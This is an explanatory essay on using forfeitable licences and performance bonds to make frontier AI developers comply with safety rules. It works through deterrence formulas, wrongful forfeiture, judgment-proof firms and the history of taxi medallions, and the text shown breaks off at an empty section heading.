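# Forfeitable licences and performance bonds as ways to make AI developers comply with safety rules

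## What forfeitable licences and performance bonds are

A forfeitable licence is a permission to operate that has a market value and that a regulator can suspend or revoke if the holder breaks the rules. A performance bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that a company posts in advance and loses, wholly or partly, if it fails to perform a stated duty. Governments use such arrangements in taxi driving, banking and mining. Both give the company something to lose from the start, and the fear of losing it is supposed to make the company follow the rules between inspections. A regulator could try the same with companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

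Suppose such a company has finished training a new model and wants to sell access to it. The rules require it to test first whether the model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The test takes six weeks and costs $20 million (the figures are invented), and a rival is about to release its own model. The managers could skip the test and report that the model passed, since no inspector is in the building. But the company also holds a licence to release models, for which another developer would pay $2 billion, and the regulator will revoke it if the deception is discovered. The managers must weigh six weeks and $20 million against some chance of losing $2 billion. How valuable the licence must be to deter cheating depends largely on how likely discovery is.

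*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, points out that a firm may be tempted to train a model without some of the required safety measures, or to drop them once the model is in use. For instance, the firm may find that its model performs and sells better without safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

### Frontier developers and their safety rules

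A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To train a model, the company runs huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The company then refines the model, tests it, and sells access through a chatbot or a connection to other firms' software.

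The case for special rules goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and that models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. They suggested several ways to enforce safety standards, including licensing.

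The main requirements of the safety rules are by now fairly settled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, laws and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and finds the same core in all of them. A developer must write and apply a safety framework, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess each model for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the risks it finds. Nearly all nine also call for security measures, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. Many require developers to report incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The main duties in both states apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and take in more than $500 million a year.

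An alternative is simply to watch these companies, which may be feasible. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and each does so once or twice a year. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also gives a fairly hopeful assessment, listing both the amount of computing a company uses and its compliance with safety-testing protocols among the things outsiders can check now or could check soon.

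But checking the second of these requires auditors with access, and the laws mostly do not provide for them. Legislators in California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills, according to CSIS, while Illinois kept it. Even with access, auditing is hard because developers build many overlapping safety techniques into a model and the software around it, and *Certified Safe* warns that it may be difficult to confirm that each one works. A data centre's electricity use and chips can show that a large training run is under way, but not whether staff tested the resulting model honestly or whether somebody weakened a safeguard after release.

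### How the two instruments work

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, define licensing as a requirement to obtain and maintain authorisation before providing goods or services. To get authorisation, a firm may have to submit its product for testing, open its premises to inspection or present a plan for managing risks. It may then have to comply with regulations to keep the authorisation.

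A forfeitable licence is an authorisation of this kind that can be resold. Its resale value is what another qualified buyer would pay for it, and the holder loses that value if the regulator revokes the licence. The regulator would presumably have to approve the buyer. If only a handful of companies can train frontier models, the bidders for a frontier licence are the holder's competitors and perhaps a few newcomers, so the price may be hard to know until somebody sells.

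The people making the decision stand to lose the licence's resale value minus any debts secured on it and any value they can recover. If a company has borrowed $1.5 billion against a $2 billion licence, much of the loss falls on its lender. A company that can sell its licence after an investigation begins but before the regulator rules may lose very little, so an effective scheme has to freeze sales once a case opens. Suspension is milder than forfeiture because the holder keeps the licence and loses only the earnings from the suspended months.

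In the simplest kind of performance bond, the company hands over cash, which the regulator or an independent agent holds until the company has done its duty. More often, a third party called a surety, typically an insurance company or a specialist firm, guarantees the bond for a fee. If the company fails in its duty, the regulator claims on the bond, the surety pays up to the agreed amount, and the surety then seeks repayment from the company. The company therefore bears the loss if it can pay. If it can't, the surety does, which gives the surety a reason to check the company's finances carefully before signing.

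Bonds can allow more proportionate penalties than licences, since a regulator can keep a tenth of a bond for a late incident report and return the rest. They also need an end date. A bond for testing a model before release can be returned soon after the release, but a bond for guarding the weights against theft would tie up the company's money for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

### Fines, liability, insurance and plain permits

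Four other arrangements look similar and work differently.

A fine is a penalty that the state collects after a violation, from whatever assets the company has. Under New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report as required or makes false statements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the maximum fine as $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies subject to the law's main duties have $500 million in annual revenue, of which $1 million is 0.2%. Legislators could set fines a thousand times higher, but the main weakness of fines is that the state may be unable to collect them. A company with too few assets to pay the penalties or damages it may owe is judgment-proof, and raising a fine beyond what the company can pay does not deter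 it further.

A $100 million fine and a $100 million bond threaten a rich company with the same loss if the company is certain to pay the fine and the chance of punishment is the same. The bond adds a modest advantage in that case, because the company has already handed over the money and no longer gains from delay.

Liability is the duty to compensate people for harm, so it arises only after harm has occurred. The victim usually has to show that the company caused the damage. A developer that skips its weapons test owes nothing if no one misuses the model. Large-scale misuse may cause damages that exceed everything the company owns.

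Insurance moves a loss from the client to the insurer. An insurer may charge a careless client more or refuse to cover it, which puts some pressure on behaviour, but it does not ordinarily ask for its money back after paying a claim. A surety that pays out on a performance bond does ask the developer to repay it, so the developer keeps the loss. Catastrophe bonds, which writers on AI risk also discuss, are easily confused with performance bonds but belong with insurance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that frontier developers could sponsor catastrophe bonds to pass their losses to investors, who would earn a high yield but lose their money if a predefined disaster occurred.

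A plain permit is an authorisation with no market value, though losing one can still harm a company. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of that administration, argues that this and later steps are in effect a licensing system. Permission to release those models was worth a great deal to Anthropic, but Anthropic could not have sold it. A company that loses a plain permit gives up only its earnings until it gets another, which may take a matter of weeks.

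| Arrangement | Who holds the asset beforehand | Who loses it | On what event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeitable licence | The company | The company, and sometimes its lenders | A proven breach, or a harm if the terms say so |
| Performance bond in cash | The regulator or an independent agent | The company | Failure in a stated duty |
| Performance bond with a surety | The surety, which has promised to pay | The surety at first, then the company through repayment | Failure in a stated duty |
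| Fine | The company, with nothing set aside | The company, up to what it has | A breach, followed by a penalty |
| Liability | The company, with nothing set aside | The company, up to what it has | Harm to someone, followed by a successful claim |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer | A loss that the policy covers |
| Plain permit | The company | The company, but only its earnings until it gets a new permit | Usually a breach |

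### Breach triggers and harm triggers

The trigger is the event that causes forfeiture. It can be a breach of a rule, whether or not anyone is harmed, or the harm itself. The company in the opening example would lose its licence under a breach trigger once the regulator proved that it had skipped the test, but under a harm trigger only once somebody used the model to make a weapon.

The same divide exists in regulation generally. Clark and Hadfield distinguish prescriptive rules, where a firm that fails to comply may face fines or lose its authority to trade, from performance-based rules, which penalise a firm for missing a required outcome, whatever methods it used. They also describe management-based regulation, in which a firm writes its own plan for handling risks and is penalised for not following it. The new AI laws rely heavily on management-based regulation, since they centre on a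 safety framework that the developer writes itself. This makes a breach trigger weaker than it sounds, because a developer can promise little in its framework and so leave the regulator little to enforce.

Harm triggers are useful because a large attack or accident is visible, so the regulator can know that it happened without having been inside the company. The regulator must still trace the harm to a particular model, which may be difficult if the attacker used several. The outcome also depends heavily on luck, since a developer that skips every test keeps its licence if no harm follows, while one that ran every test properly can lose its licence over a misuse that nobody foresaw.

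For the gravest risks, a trigger based on harm may operate only when it is too late to matter. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let a court halt a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, adds that the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed involved no harm on that scale. If legislators tied forfeiture to actual harm of that size, none of those incidents would have triggered it.

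A breach trigger can operate years before any harm occurs. It can also cover past conduct. An analysis in Lawfare suggests that a licence to deploy a model could depend on how safely the company trained it. But a breach trigger relies heavily on the detection probability, the chance that the regulator finds a given violation, proves it and punishes it. Incident reporting falls between the two kinds of trigger because something has to go wrong first, perhaps without much damage, but the breach is the company's failure to report it.

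### Where a licence gets its price

A licence has a price only if it is scarce or costly to obtain. If any competent company can get one in a week for a $10,000 fee, nobody will pay much more than $10,000 for a used one, and a holder threatened with revocation stands to lose only about that much plus the week. An expensive approval process raises the price because a buyer would pay to avoid it. A cap on the number of licences can raise the price much further. It keeps competitors out, so holders can earn rents, which are earnings above the normal return, and a buyer will pay for the rents it expects to collect over the life of the licence. The classic example is the taxi medallion, a transferable permit, limited in number, that allows one vehicle to work as a taxi.

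This leaves customers with higher prices and less choice. A bond avoids that problem because the regulator sets its amount, which can be the same whether three companies post one or a hundred. But a company must tie up cash or pay a surety to post a bond, and a small firm that would have followed the rules may be unable to afford a large one.

The closest AI equivalent to a scarce, saleable permission is a tradable computing permit, proposed in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026). A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits for shares of it. A developer with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run. The cap would give the permits a price, and a regulator could in principle confiscate them, although Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties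 for enforcement.

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction in the United States or the European Union appears to issue AI developers licences that are capped in number and can be sold. This is less certain for China and other countries. New York requires large developers to register. The US executive order of June 2026 on access to new models disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The evidence on forfeitable stakes therefore has to come from other industries, whose companies and violations may be quite unlike those in AI.

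## How large the stake must be to deter a violation

Economists have a simple formula for how much a company must stand to lose to make breaking a rule unprofitable. It assumes that a company will break the rule whenever it expects to profit. Many companies behave better than that, but a regulator can't tell in advance which ones, so the formula is a sensible place to start.

### The basic condition

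Let *g* be the gain from a violation, meaning the cost it saves plus any extra profit it brings. Let *p* be the detection probability and *F* the stake. A company that breaks the rule gains *g* for certain and loses *F* with probability *p*, so on average it ends up ahead by *g* − *pF*. A company that complies gains nothing and loses nothing. Complying therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

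*pF* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *g*/*p*.

The company in the earlier example could skip a $20 million weapons test and release its model six weeks early. If the six weeks are worth another $180 million in profit, *g* is $200 million. With a 10% chance of punishment, the company must have $2 billion at stake, which is what its licence was worth. If the chance is 1%, it must have $20 billion at stake.

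A detection probability of 10% isn't especially low, because several steps must succeed before a company loses anything. Suppose that inspectors or whistleblowers uncover 40% of violations, that the regulator can prove half of those, and that it revokes the licence in half of the cases it proves. Then *p* is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%.

A regulator will probably catch a company that cheats at every release, but the stake needed to deter the company is no smaller. Suppose the company skips the test at up to ten releases and stops if the regulator catches it. With *p* at 10%, the chance of being caught is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the expected loss on a $2 billion stake is about $1.3 billion. On average the company skips about 6.5 tests and gains $200 million from each, which also comes to $1.3 billion. In practice the chance of catching the company may rise, because, as Stigler (1974) argues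 in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the agency learns an offender's habits with each arrest. He concludes that a criminal has a strong incentive to make very few attempts for very large sums. An AI developer might likewise comply for years and cheat only on the release that matters most, when *g* is far above its usual level.

The formula also assumes that the company cares only about average results. A smaller stake may deter a cautious board. A company close to bankruptcy may break the rules even when the stake is large, because it expects to lose the licence to its creditors anyway.

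### Wrongful forfeiture

Inspectors make mistakes, and safety tests can give ambiguous results, so a regulator will sometimes take the stake of a company that did nothing wrong. Call the chance of this *q*. Complying now costs *qF* on average, while cheating brings *g* − *pF*, where *p* is the whole chance that a cheating company loses its stake. Complying pays when −*qF* ≥ *g* − *pF*, which rearranges to

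(*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *g*.

With *p* at 10% and *q* at 2%, the stake that deters a $200 million violation rises from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Errors matter much more when detection is weak:

| Chance that a cheating company loses its stake | Stake required if no honest company loses its stake | Stake required if 2% of honest companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.4 billion | $0.42 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
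| 5% | $4 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 3% | $6.7 billion | $20 billion |
| 2% | $10 billion | No stake is enough |
| 1% | $20 billion | No stake is enough |

Once *q* is as high as *p*, an honest company is as likely to lose its stake as a dishonest one, so raising the stake does not add any deterrence. Stigler makes the same point about criminal courts, where convicting innocent people encourages crime by reducing what a person can gain from staying innocent.

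Errors also cost honest companies money. With $2.5 billion at stake and *q* at 2%, a company that runs every test properly has an expected loss of $50 million at each release, more than twice what the test costs. Some companies may decide not to enter the business on those terms. Careful appeals reduce these errors, but they also let some guilty companies off. If an appeal procedure cuts *q* to 1% and *p* to 8%, the required stake rises to about $2.9 billion.

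### The licence version

A bond has a fixed amount, but the value of a licence depends on what its holder can earn with it. Let *R* be the yearly rent that the licence brings its holder, and let *r* be the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which investors mark down money they will receive later. If the rent continues for ever and the first payment comes in a year, the licence is worth

*R*/(1 + *r*) + *R*/(1 + *r*)² + *R*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *R*/*r*.

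Putting this in place of *F* gives the condition for a licence, *pR*/*r* ≥ *g*.

With a rent of $500 million a year and a discount rate of 10%, the licence is worth $5 billion. If a company that cheats has a 5% chance of losing the licence, its expected loss is $250 million, which is enough to deter a violation worth $200 million but not one worth $300 million. The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 20%, the same licence is worth $2.5 billion, the expected loss is $125 million, and the $200 million violation would be profitable. The result also depends on the rent lasting, which is doubtful in an industry that replaces its products within months.

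The threat of losing a licence deters a company only through the rent it would lose, meaning the earnings it couldn't replace by putting its resources to other uses. That rent may be a small part of what the company earns. A developer that loses its licence can still lease its chips to somebody else, and its engineers can find other work. If the chips bring in as much from a new user as they did before, the developer doesn't lose their value along with the licence, even if they cost $10 billion.

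A licence gives its holder the same incentive to comply whether the holder bought it or got it free. Suppose one developer paid $5 billion for its licence at auction and another received one free from the government. If either could sell its licence for $5 billion today, either would lose that amount on revocation. The buyer can't recover the auction payment by complying or by cheating, so the payment doesn't affect its choice. Taxi medallions show that a licence can start out almost free and still become valuable. *Specialized Assets and Taxi Regulation* (Gallick and Sisk, 1984) reports that cities apparently charged the first owners only nominal fees, while later entrants had to buy a medallion from an existing owner. The paper argues that serious violations are unlikely as long as the loss at least matches the present value of the gain from violating, and that the price of a medallion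 is the present value of its future earnings. Giving licences away creates a windfall for the first holders, which is a reason to auction them, but an auction can weaken the incentive if the winner borrows heavily to pay for the licence.

### Where the argument comes from

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. He concluded that criminals may have the same motives as other people but different costs and benefits. If they care only about the average outcome, the deterrent is the punishment multiplied by the probability of conviction. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts as $100.

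*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applied this reasoning to the people who enforce the law. An officer may take a bribe if he is unlikely to be caught and can easily find another job that pays as well. The government can pay him more than he would earn elsewhere, so that he loses income if he is dismissed, and recover the extra pay by charging an entrance fee for the job. The fee is in effect a bond, because the officer pays it at the start and earns it back only if he keeps the job.

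Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would keep promises that no court would enforce. In their model, a firm promises high quality, which customers can't check until they have bought the product. A firm that delivers lower quality makes a one-time extra profit, but all customers hear of it and never buy from that firm again. At a competitive price, losing those future sales doesn't deter the firm, because it earns no rent on them. The firm stays honest only if the price is high enough that the present value of its future rents exceeds the gain from cheating once. At an interest rate of 5%, the rents can deter cheating that gains the firm up to 20 times their yearly amount. If customers discovered only one deception in twenty, that limit would fall to one year's rents.

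Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) used a similar argument to explain why employers may pay more than the going wage. An employer that can't watch its workers all the time wants them to have something to lose if it catches them shirking and fires them.

A frontier licence would give a developer the same kind of premium, but customers could not police the developer as Klein and Leffler describe. Customers soon learn from using an AI model whether it writes good code, but not whether the developer tested it honestly for knowledge of biological weapons, and most of the people who would suffer from such a weapon are not customers. A regulator would have to detect violations for them, and would be much less likely to succeed than the customers in Klein and Leffler's model, who are certain to detect cheating.

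### Replacing inspections with a larger stake

Since only the product *pF* matters, a regulator that halves its chance of catching violations can keep the same deterrence by doubling the stake. Becker argued that police and courts cost money, while a higher fine costs society very little. If offenders cared only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy would therefore be to bring *p* as close to zero as possible and make the fine enormous.

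But no bond or licence can deter a violation that nobody will ever discover, because *p* is then zero and so is the stake multiplied by *p*. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, model an employer who asks workers for a bond. A worker gains 1 unit by shirking, so the bond must be at least 1/*p* to prevent it. They have to assume that shirking carries some risk of discovery even if the employer spends nothing on monitoring, and they argue that a manager who organises the work will notice some of it anyway. In an AI company, the equivalent might be a colleague who reads the test results or a log that an engineer checks for some other reason. If only one executive knows that a result is false and no record contradicts it, a larger stake won't deter the violation.

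Also, a big penalty may not make up for a small chance of punishment as fully as the formula implies. Becker cites studies of seven types of serious crime in American states, which found that the number of offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. The offenders were mostly individuals in the 1960s, and a company with lawyers and accountants may calculate differently. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a $20 billion stake and a 1% chance of detection when a $2 billion stake and a 10% chance are available.

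### Five conditions

For a forfeitable stake to make AI developers follow safety rules, five conditions have to hold:

1. The stake is large enough compared with the gain from the violation.
2. Violations come to light often enough, and with good enough evidence.
3. The regulator will really take the stake when it has proved a breach.
4. The stake keeps its value until then.
5. The person who decides whether to cheat bears the loss.

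Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. If the regulator is willing to revoke a licence in only half of the cases it proves, doubling the stake restores the deterrence. If the licence will lose half its value before the regulator rules, doubling its initial value does the same. No stake can deter violations if they are never detected or if the regulator is never willing to take the stake.

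The decision-maker's own incentives need a separate calculation. Suppose the chief executive owns 2% of the company. Her share of a $2 billion loss is $40 million, and her share of a $200 million gain is $4 million, so with a 10% chance of punishment her expected loss equals her gain, as it does for the company. But if the board has promised her a $10 million bonus for releasing the model on time, she gains $14 million by skipping the test, against an expected loss of $4 million. She may also expect to sell her shares before anyone finds out.

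### Companies that own too little

The most obvious objection is that a company may be judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. Such a person treats the liability as if it were $30,000. A power company with assets of $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, then spend too little on running it safely.

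Shavell also shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where people pay for harm only if they were careless, than under strict liability, where they pay however careful they were. Suppose that an accident would cost $10 billion and that a $50 million safety measure would cut its probability from 2% to 1% (these figures are invented). The measure is worth taking because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it reduces the company's chance of losing everything by one percentage point, so the company will take it only if it owns at least $5 billion. Under negligence, the measure removes the whole 2% chance of having to pay, so $2.5 billion is enough. This favours breach triggers over harm triggers, as long as the regulator can detect a breach, because a company that is sure to keep its stake if it follows the rules has a stronger reason to follow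 them than one that may lose its stake through bad luck anyway.

A performance bond partly answers the objection, because the company has to find the money before it may start. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) considers similar rules that bar parties from a dangerous activity unless they have enough assets. He finds that these rules may improve decisions about risk but may also exclude some poorer parties whose participation would be desirable. Compulsory insurance may work less well if the insurer can't see how careful its client is, since the client then has less reason to be careful. A surety's guarantee has the same weakness when the company is too poor to repay the surety.

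If licences can be sold and their number is capped, even a young developer with little cash could have a stake of several billion dollars in its licence.

### Small breaches and large ones

If a regulator takes the whole stake for every breach, a company willing to commit a small breach has little reason not to commit a large one. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose his hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Stigler argues that expected penalties should rise with the gain from the offence, so that a larger crime never looks better than a smaller one.

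Dickens and colleagues reply that this is no great problem for an employer who can demand a bond of any size, because a large enough bond deters every kind of misconduct, including the small first offence. That works for deliberate violations, but companies also break rules by mistake. Suppose an AI developer misses a reporting deadline through confusion and expects a 50% chance of losing its $2 billion licence. The licence is now worth only $1 billion to it, so a cover-up or another violation that carries a 10% chance of losing that value has an expected loss of $100 million, down from $200 million. If the violation would gain the developer $200 million, it has become attractive.

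Partial forfeiture, which Dickens and colleagues themselves suggest, deals with this fairly well. With *p* at 10%, a $100 million penalty deters a breach worth $10 million, and the regulator can hold the rest of the stake in reserve for worse breaches. Suspending a licence can serve the same purpose.

### Regulators who profit from a forfeiture

If the regulator keeps the forfeited money, it has an incentive to declare breaches that never happened. Dickens and colleagues describe the same problem with employers, who could falsely accuse an honest worker of shirking to keep the bond. False declarations raise *q*. If *q* rises from 2% to 6% while *p* stays at 10%, the stake needed to deter a $200 million violation doubles from $2.5 billion to $5 billion.

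Giving the money to a third party removes only part of the temptation. Suppose someone holds $10,000 of another person's money and can give it to charity but never keep it. They probably still shouldn't be trusted with it, because they could threaten to give it away unless the owner did them a favour. A government that can revoke a licence worth billions could similarly press a developer for concessions that have nothing to do with safety. Requiring an independent court to confirm the breach seems a better protection, if the court can act quickly and understands the evidence.

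A regulator funded by forfeitures might also monitor too little. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper, argues that enforcers who earn money for each detection may avoid intensive monitoring because it would deter offenders and so reduce their revenue. Paying forfeited money into the general budget avoids this problem, as long as the regulator has enough other funding.

### Why employers rarely demand large bonds

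Dickens and colleagues found that private employers in America monitored workers heavily and rarely used explicit cash bonds, although large stakes should in theory be a less expensive deterrent. In 1983, about 7% of private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and businesses were spending roughly $12 billion a year on security. Many firms checked every expense claim at least partly, when they could have checked a few and punished cheats severely. Even with this monitoring, estimates of employee theft ranged from $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

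The paper considers several explanations for why employers rarely take bonds from workers. Workers' lack of cash is not enough to explain it, because employers rarely took even the cash workers had. Nor does the evidence fit the explanation that workers fear employers will claim the bond dishonestly. If it did, workers would trust large, established firms with bigger bonds, because those firms have reputations to protect, and would accept lower pay from them net of the bond, but large firms paid more. The law may also be an obstacle. American and English courts refuse to enforce a contract term that fixes damages far above the actual loss, and a bond that makes up for rare detection has to be far above it. The paper suggests that fairness may matter most. Managers are reluctant to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion to the offence, and workers who feel mistrusted may do less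 than they otherwise would.

The rule about contract damages is probably the least serious of these obstacles for AI regulation, because a legislature can write forfeiture into a statute. Shortage of cash would matter more for start-ups than for the largest developers. The fairness problem applies to AI regulation almost unchanged. Becker noticed it in criminal law, where judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very harsh. If a regulator can prove 20% of violations and is willing to revoke a $2 billion licence in half of the cases it proves, the expected loss from a violation is $200 million. If the licence is worth $10 billion but the regulator is willing to revoke it in only a tenth of the cases it proves, the expected loss is still $200 million, so making the stake five times larger adds no deterrence.

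Losing goodwill could also do harm, since safety regulators depend on engineers and managers who report problems voluntarily. In a field experiment, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied how closely a firm checked its employees during their normal work. A significant fraction of employees behaved roughly as the formula predicts and cheated more when the firm checked less, but a substantial proportion didn't change their behaviour. These differences were related to how employees felt the firm treated them in general. A regulator that threatens every developer with ruin over minor breaches might therefore deter the opportunists but lose the cooperation of people who would have followed the rules anyway.

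## Taxi medallions as security for good behaviour

New York's taxi medallions come close to the licence in the formula. They are scarce, their owners can sell them, and the city can suspend or revoke them. Their price has ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $1 million, while a driver who takes a tourist the long way round gains perhaps $10. Taxi drivers should therefore be among the easiest people to discipline with a forfeitable licence.

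Gallick and Sisk argued in 1984 that the threat of losing a medallion, which gives owners a reason to behave well, may be an economic reason for having medallions. At the time, most economists regarded taxis as an ordinary competitive trade, with many small firms selling much the same service, and saw the cap on the number of taxis as a favour to the owners.

### Why taxi rules need enforcing

The cost of a taxi trip depends on its distance, duration and destination. The destination matters because a driver who goes to a quiet suburb may come back empty. Without regulation, passengers would have to compare offers from several drivers, and drivers would look for the most profitable passengers. A fixed fare per mile avoids this searching, most of which Gallick and Sisk think is wasted because experienced drivers would largely agree on what a given trip is worth.

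A fixed fare makes some trips more profitable than others. Drivers gain by refusing a passenger bound for the suburbs and waiting for someone else, so regulators require them to carry everyone. Drivers also gain by running worse cabs, because passengers who no longer shop around on price are unlikely to compare the quality of the cabs. Regulators therefore set vehicle standards as well.

Seattle's experiment with deregulation suggests what can happen without such rules. In 1979 Amtrak opened the taxi rank at its station there to all cabs. Long lines formed, drivers loitered inside looking for passengers, and independent drivers clashed with the cheaper fleets. At the airport, a cab that refused a customer went to a holding area instead of the back of the line and was soon at the front again, so drivers turned down short trips. Amtrak went back to franchised taxis in 1983. Deregulation seems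 to have worked for cabs dispatched by radio, which suggests that the trouble lay mainly with cabs that picked up passengers without a booking.

A passenger who has already got in depends on the driver to take the direct route. Local people who are cheated can punish the driver by taking their business elsewhere, as in Klein and Leffler's theory. Visitors don't know which companies are honest and will probably never ride with the same one again. Boycotts by local people don't protect visitors either, because drivers can usually tell the two groups apart and cheat only visitors. Suing isn't worthwhile, since the loss is small and hard to prove.

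Gallick and Sisk's answer is a regulator that acts on complaints, which passengers can easily make by phone or letter. A visitor who is taken on a detour still has to notice it before complaining. Complaints in New York have been rare, at about one for every 6,400 taxi trips.

### A month's suspension with and without a medallion

When the regulator finds a violation, it can suspend the cab's right to operate. The owner can't avoid the penalty by hiring another driver, because the cab itself has to stay off the road. Gallick and Sisk assume for simplicity that the owner is also the driver.

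In their example, the cab is worth $15,000, the medallion is worth $50,000, and both should earn their owner 10% a year. A month without the cab costs $15,000 × 0.10 ÷ 12, or $125. A month without the medallion costs another $417, so the suspension costs $542 instead of $125. The difference may be larger, since an owner without a medallion could probably use the car for something else during the month.

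A $542 penalty is enough to deter a $10 overcharge if the regulator punishes at least one offence in 54. If the penalty is $125, the regulator must punish about one in 12. Revoking the medallion would cost the owner $50,000, so punishing one offence in 5,000 would be enough. Most of a medallion's power to deter small offences therefore comes from the threat of revocation. But Gallick and Sisk note that revocation may be too extreme for regular use, and that long suspensions could disrupt service to passengers. If regulators only ever impose short suspensions, the medallion's high price adds fairly little deterrence.

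A suspension is easier to enforce than a fine because other drivers help enforce it. They get the suspended cab's customers, so they will report an owner who goes on working, or even confront him physically. They have no reason to help the city collect a fine, and the driver who owes it may have to keep driving to earn the money. Other drivers' help is useful only after the regulator has found the original violation, because they can see whether a cab has a valid medallion but not whether its driver is overcharging a passenger. AI companies would similarly notice if a suspended rival went on selling its model, but they would probably not notice a falsified safety test.

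London managed without a cap on the number of taxis. It regulated fares, required drivers to accept all customers, and required taxis to turn in a smaller circle than ordinary cars. The turning requirement made taxis considerably more expensive, and nobody outside the trade would pay extra for the feature. An owner who had to leave the trade would lose the extra money he had spent on it, so he would accept any fine or suspension that cost him less than leaving. But he might avoid most of that loss by selling the taxi to another London driver. Gallick and Sisk concede that they can't explain why such a buyer would pay less, and suggest that the licence may not have been transferable.

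### What the mass-produced car changed

Cities regulated taxis for decades, and in some cases for centuries, before they had medallions. Gallick and Sisk suggest that drivers in that period already had something to lose. Coaches and early motor cabs were luxury vehicles, so a used one probably sold for much less than a new one. Other drivers might also refuse to buy a cab from somebody who had broken the rules. In addition, the driver needed an occupational licence, which took up to a year of study and apprenticeship and was of little use in any other job. (The working paper gives no source for the length of the training.)

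After the First World War, mass production made cars cheap, and an ordinary family car could now serve as a taxi. Anyone with a car could carry passengers at the busiest hours, on the most profitable routes and below the regulated fare, then go home. If the city caught him, he could sell the car or keep it for his own use, and lose almost nothing. This put drivers who charged the official fare and served everybody at a disadvantage. The medallion then gave taxi owners something to lose if they broke the rules, as the specialised taxi had done before.

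This account is plausible, but Gallick and Sisk had little data to support it. They say they would need to document what it cost to resell an early taxi and how the new cars affected occupational licensing. Their paper is theoretical. It does not measure compliance or compare overcharging and refusals before and after a city introduced medallions, and they leave the size of the benefits to later research.

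### The monopoly explanation

The usual explanation for taxi medallions is that taxi owners persuaded cities to limit competition. Gallick and Sisk accept that professional cab associations campaigned for vehicle licences in the late 1920s, no doubt in their own interest, but argue that selfish campaigns can still benefit the public.

New York's history fits the monopoly explanation better. *Villain or Bogeyman?* (Schaller and Gilbert, 1996) describes the city's Haas Act of 1937 as a response to a glut of cabs that depressed drivers' earnings and congested the streets. The number of cabs had peaked at 21,000 in 1931. The act stopped the city from issuing more licences, and the number of licences fell from 13,500 to 11,787 as some owners left the trade.

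The price of medallions provides a test of the two explanations. Gallick and Sisk expect regulators to issue new medallions as demand grows, keeping the real value of each roughly constant in the long run. A cartel of owners would want the number held down so that the price climbed. The Haas Act allowed the city to issue more licences after an administrative procedure, but the city never did, and a 1971 rewrite of the law dropped the provision. Mayor Koch tried to relax the cap in the 1980s and failed. By the mid-1990s an individual medallion sold for $155,000 and a fleet medallion for $220,000. A regulator that wanted only a reasonable deposit against overcharging would have had no reason to let the price rise so far.

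Both explanations can be partly true, since a city can use a medallion as security even if owners lobbied for it as a privilege. For AI regulation, it matters more whether medallions changed how drivers behaved. Researchers could test this by comparing refusals and overcharging across cities with expensive medallions, cheap ones and none, or by checking whether violations rise when the price of a medallion falls.

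Casual evidence from New York isn't encouraging. According to Schaller and Gilbert, the most frequent complaints about the city's taxis in the 1990s included reckless driving, overcharging and refusing passengers, particularly members of minorities and people going to the outer boroughs. On Gallick and Sisk's account, the medallion was supposed to prevent much of this. The threat of losing a licence worth $155,000 clearly did not stop these violations, though they might have been even more common without it.

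### How far New York used the threat

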